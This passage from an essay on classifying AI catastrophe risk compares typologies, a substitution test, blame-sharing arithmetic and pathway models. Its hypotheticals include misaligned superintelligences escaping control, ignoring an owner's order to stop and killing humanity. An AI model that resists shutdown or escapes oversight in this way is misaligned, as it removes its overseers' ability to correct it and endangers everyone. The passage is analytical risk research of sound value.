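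Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculator illustrates the test. Replacing it with an aligned AI would prevent the disaster, because an aligned AI would solve the mathematical problem within sensible limits. Whether careful people would prevent it depends on what they could find out. If the machine passed every available test, they would release it too, and the catastrophe is agent-driven. If an ordinary review would have revealed the faulty goal, careful people would also have prevented the disaster. The classification can therefore change as testing improves, because some machine failures that were once unavoidable would then count as human failures to take care.

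If a small group rules the world through an obedient superintelligence, the catastrophe is human-driven, because replacing the group would prevent it. Replacing the AI with one that does what its makers intend would change nothing, since it already does. The catastrophe is also human-driven when someone deliberately releases an AI to kill everyone, because an AI aligned with that person would do the same.

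Whether a catastrophe is human-driven or agent-driven can change after the release. If the owner regrets the decision the next day and the machine ignores the order to stop, more care by the owner no longer helps, whereas an AI that still obeyed the owner would stop. Preventing such releases is therefore a problem of human behaviour, but containing the machine afterwards is much the same as containing any rogue AI.

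The test also requires a decision about how many people to replace. In a race, one careful company may only delay the disaster. In the story about arrest predictions, one fair-minded employer would help a few applicants but would not stop the cycle. Replacing everyone involved would prevent both disasters. Persuading everyone to change is unrealistic, though, and laws or treaties may be the nearest practical equivalent. The test should therefore be run twice, first with a single careful person or company and then with everyone careful. If the answers differ, that suggests the cause is structural.

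One objection is that the substitutions are artificial, because careful people would have built a different AI in the first place. Specifying when they take charge reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Real experiments can approximate half of the test. For example, Anthropic changed the model while keeping a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack the same.

### Why shares of the blame need not add up

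When a catastrophe needs both a faulty AI and reckless people, it is tempting to ask what percentage of the risk comes from each. Invented figures show why there may be no single answer. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is as follows:

| | No race | Race |
|---|---|---|
| AI aligned | 0% | 1% |
| AI misaligned | 2% | 10% |

If the risk is 10 per cent in a world with both misalignment and a race, solving only misalignment might reduce it to 1 per cent, a reduction of 9 percentage points. Ending only the race might reduce it to 2 per cent, a reduction of 8. The two reductions add up to 17 points, which is more than the original risk of 10 per cent.

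Of the 10 points, 7 exist only when misalignment and the race occur together, 2 come from misalignment alone, and 1 comes from the race alone. Solving either problem removes the shared 7, so both solutions get credit for them. The value of one solution therefore depends on whether the other is already in place. Ending the race is worth 8 points while AI is misaligned, but only 1 point once misalignment is solved.

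The shares can be made to add up by averaging each cause's reduction in risk over both orders of removal. This method, which game theorists call the Shapley value, gives 5.5 points to misalignment and 4.5 to the race. It may divide blame fairly, but it is a poor guide to action because a government deciding what to do next needs to know how much the risk would fall from its current level. In this example, the risk would fall by 9 points if misalignment were removed, or by 8 if the race were.

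Solving one problem might not reduce the overall risk. If a would-be tyrant owned the only superintelligence, for example, the risk of catastrophe might be 10 per cent with a misaligned system, because it might escape, and also 10 per cent with an aligned one, because it would obey. Aligning the system would then change only the kind of catastrophe to expect.

Sienicki and Sienicki explain that average losses in different areas, such as electricity and finance, can be added even if a failure in one makes failure in the other more likely, as long as the losses are in the same units and none is counted twice. But each loss has to be estimated with all the interactions present. Adding the 2 per cent and the 1 per cent from the separate scenarios above would give 3 per cent and miss most of the danger.

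### Four cases in the main schemes

The table below applies eight of the schemes and the substitution test to four cases. In the last case, a company rushes to release a superintelligence with unintended goals because a rival is close behind, and the superintelligence kills everyone. Some entries are judgements, because the schemes' sources do not discuss every case.

| Scheme | Solar-system calculator | Obedient machine of a small group | Deliberately released destroyer | Misaligned system deployed in a race |
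|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom in 2002 | Bang, badly programmed superintelligence | Shriek, totalitarian regime | Bang, but with no entry of its own | Bang, badly programmed superintelligence |
| Yampolskiy | By mistake, before deployment | On purpose, before deployment | On purpose, before deployment | By mistake or independently |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident | Misuse | Misuse | Accident with a structural cause |
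| British summit of 2023 | Loss of control | Misuse | Misuse, then loss of control | Loss of control |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AI | Malicious use | Malicious use | AI race and rogue AI |
| Critch and Russell | Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the makers expected | Type 5 or 6 if the group intends harm | Type 5, or type 6 for a state | Type 4 if the makers expected a substantial risk, otherwise type 3 |
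| Google DeepMind | Misalignment | No clear place | Misuse if a user releases it, no clear place if the developer does | Misalignment with a structural cause |
| Grey and Segerie | Misalignment | Misuse, or systemic risk through concentrated power | Misuse | Misalignment, amplified by a race |
| Substitution test | Agent-driven if no test could find the fault | Human-driven | Human-driven until the machine stops obeying | Both, if proper testing would find the fault |

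Most of the schemes classify the calculator case, under different names, as a failure in which the machine does something its makers did not want. Critch and Russell's is the exception, because its tree depends on what the makers expected.

The obedient machine is harder to classify. Google DeepMind's categories have no clear place for it because its developer wants the harm. Grey and Segerie could put it under misuse, because people choose the harm, or under systemic risk, because they discuss concentrated power there. This uncertainty matters in practice because customer checks and refusal training can restrain users but offer little protection if the developer who controls these safeguards is the tyrant.

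Bostrom's typology and the British summit's each put the calculator and the system deployed in a race in the same category, since they record what happens but not why anyone took the risk. Schemes that mention a race add useful information, because they suggest regulation as a response as well as alignment research. They can do this without hiding the faulty AI only if they allow a catastrophe to have two labels, which is a good reason not to require that each catastrophe fit exactly one category.

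### Dimensions instead of boxes

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk by seven features and then traces a route from its source to the harm. The features are:

- Intent: whether the harm is deliberate.
- Competency: whether it comes from an AI's ability or from its failure.
- Entity: whether it comes from people, from AI, or from both.
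- Polarity: whether one agent or several are involved.
- Linearity: whether causes follow one another simply or interact through feedback.
- Reach: whether the harm spreads to people outside the activity.
- Order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect.

Each answer suggests remedies. For example, deliberate harm calls for checks on customers and stronger security, while harm from an AI itself calls for more visibility into what agents do, or AIs that do not act as agents. A planner can therefore combine remedies for several features of the same risk.

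Chin applied the features to six risks. The entity feature is the closest to the distinction between agent-driven and human-driven catastrophe, but it has a definite value for only two of the six. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are deliberate and come from people. Sudden loss of control comes from a competent AI, and its intent is "variable" because the AI need not mean any harm. For the other four risks, including cyberattacks and gradual loss of control, the entity is "variable".

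This entry could accurately describe risks that come in both forms. A person can direct a cyberattack, or an AI can carry one out alone. But readers can't use the entry to choose between remedies for people and remedies for AI until someone describes a particular attack. Chin concedes that the choice of features is subjective. Some entries are also inconsistent, since the main discussion gives gradual loss of control a variable order and the summary table lists it as a direct effect.

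The features can also make different dangers look alike. Chin suggests that AI surveillance by an authoritarian government has a similar profile to a weapon of mass destruction, because in both cases people deliberately use a capable system. But a germ weapon attack may be over in weeks, while a surveillance state might last for centuries, and none of the seven features covers whether people could recover.

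Chin's routes supply some of the missing detail. Each runs from a hazard to an event and then to a consequence. In sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons and drones, and humanity dies out. Most precautions against this have to come early, by halting development before the AI becomes too capable. In gradual loss of control, the hazard is generally useful AI, which few people would want to prevent, so more of the precautions come later, by protecting people's incomes and influence. The sudden case is compared to the Chilean military coup of 1973, which people carried out without any AI. The coup illustrates how quickly an established government can lose control, but it is little evidence of whether a machine could do the same.

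### Linked pathways

Sienicki and Sienicki use failure-mode analysis to examine how a harmful process could start, spread and get past the barriers meant to stop it. They treat autonomous misalignment, human misuse, organisational failure and competition as separate pathways that can affect one another. For example, a race might lead a company to shorten its tests and release a misaligned system, which might then reach critical infrastructure because of poor access controls. Each link needs its own evidence, and breaking a necessary link blocks that route to catastrophe.

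The pathways depend on different conditions. For autonomous misalignment, Sienicki and Sienicki consider an AI's capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and strategic skill, how far its behaviour departs from what people intended, and how weak the safeguards are. Their simpler list for misuse includes capability, access, how harmful the user's purpose is and how weak the safeguards are. It omits autonomy because a system that only answers questions can still help a terrorist. Requiring human approval for every action would therefore be more effective against a misaligned agent than against a terrorist, who would approve the harmful action.

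They also decline to multiply the ingredients, because a single zero would make the whole risk zero. An AI with no direct access to tools would then appear harmless even if people acted on its advice. This is sensible, and the same caution applies to typologies that treat one missing feature as proof that a danger is absent.

The analysis separates causes from outcomes more carefully than most of the schemes in the table. Sienicki and Sienicki consider human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and write the total risk in a form equivalent to:

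total risk = c × (1 − q) + d

Here c is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if that catastrophe happens, and d is the chance of reaching one of them without such a catastrophe, for example by gradually losing control. With invented values of 20 per cent for c, 75 per cent for q and 3 per cent for d, the total is 8 per cent, or 5 per cent if the typology covers only sudden disasters.

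The formula also guards against a misleading comparison. Suppose 100 possible futures include 20 catastrophes, 5 of them permanent. A new safeguard prevents 10 of the recoverable catastrophes and 1 of the permanent ones. Of the 9 that remain, 4 are permanent, so the permanent share rises from 25 to 44 per cent. AI catastrophes would look deadlier, although fewer futures would end in permanent loss.

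For the system deployed in a race, linked pathways are clearly better than mutually exclusive categories because they include both the race and the machine's faulty goals, and they show where a regulator or an engineer could intervene. The distinction between agent-driven and human-driven catastrophe remains, since misuse and autonomous misalignment are still separate pathways with separate safeguards, but it now applies to particular steps in a catastrophe. A step is agent-driven if the AI's own goals determine what happens next, even if people's choices determined the previous step.

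The drawback is that pathways are harder to count and compare. A survey can ask experts to rate four categories, but the number of routes through a network grows quickly as the analyst adds links. Chin assigns no probabilities, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not specify the function that would combine their four pathways into one risk. They describe how a race and a misaligned AI might make each other worse, but neither paper yet provides a measured number to replace the invented 7 points.
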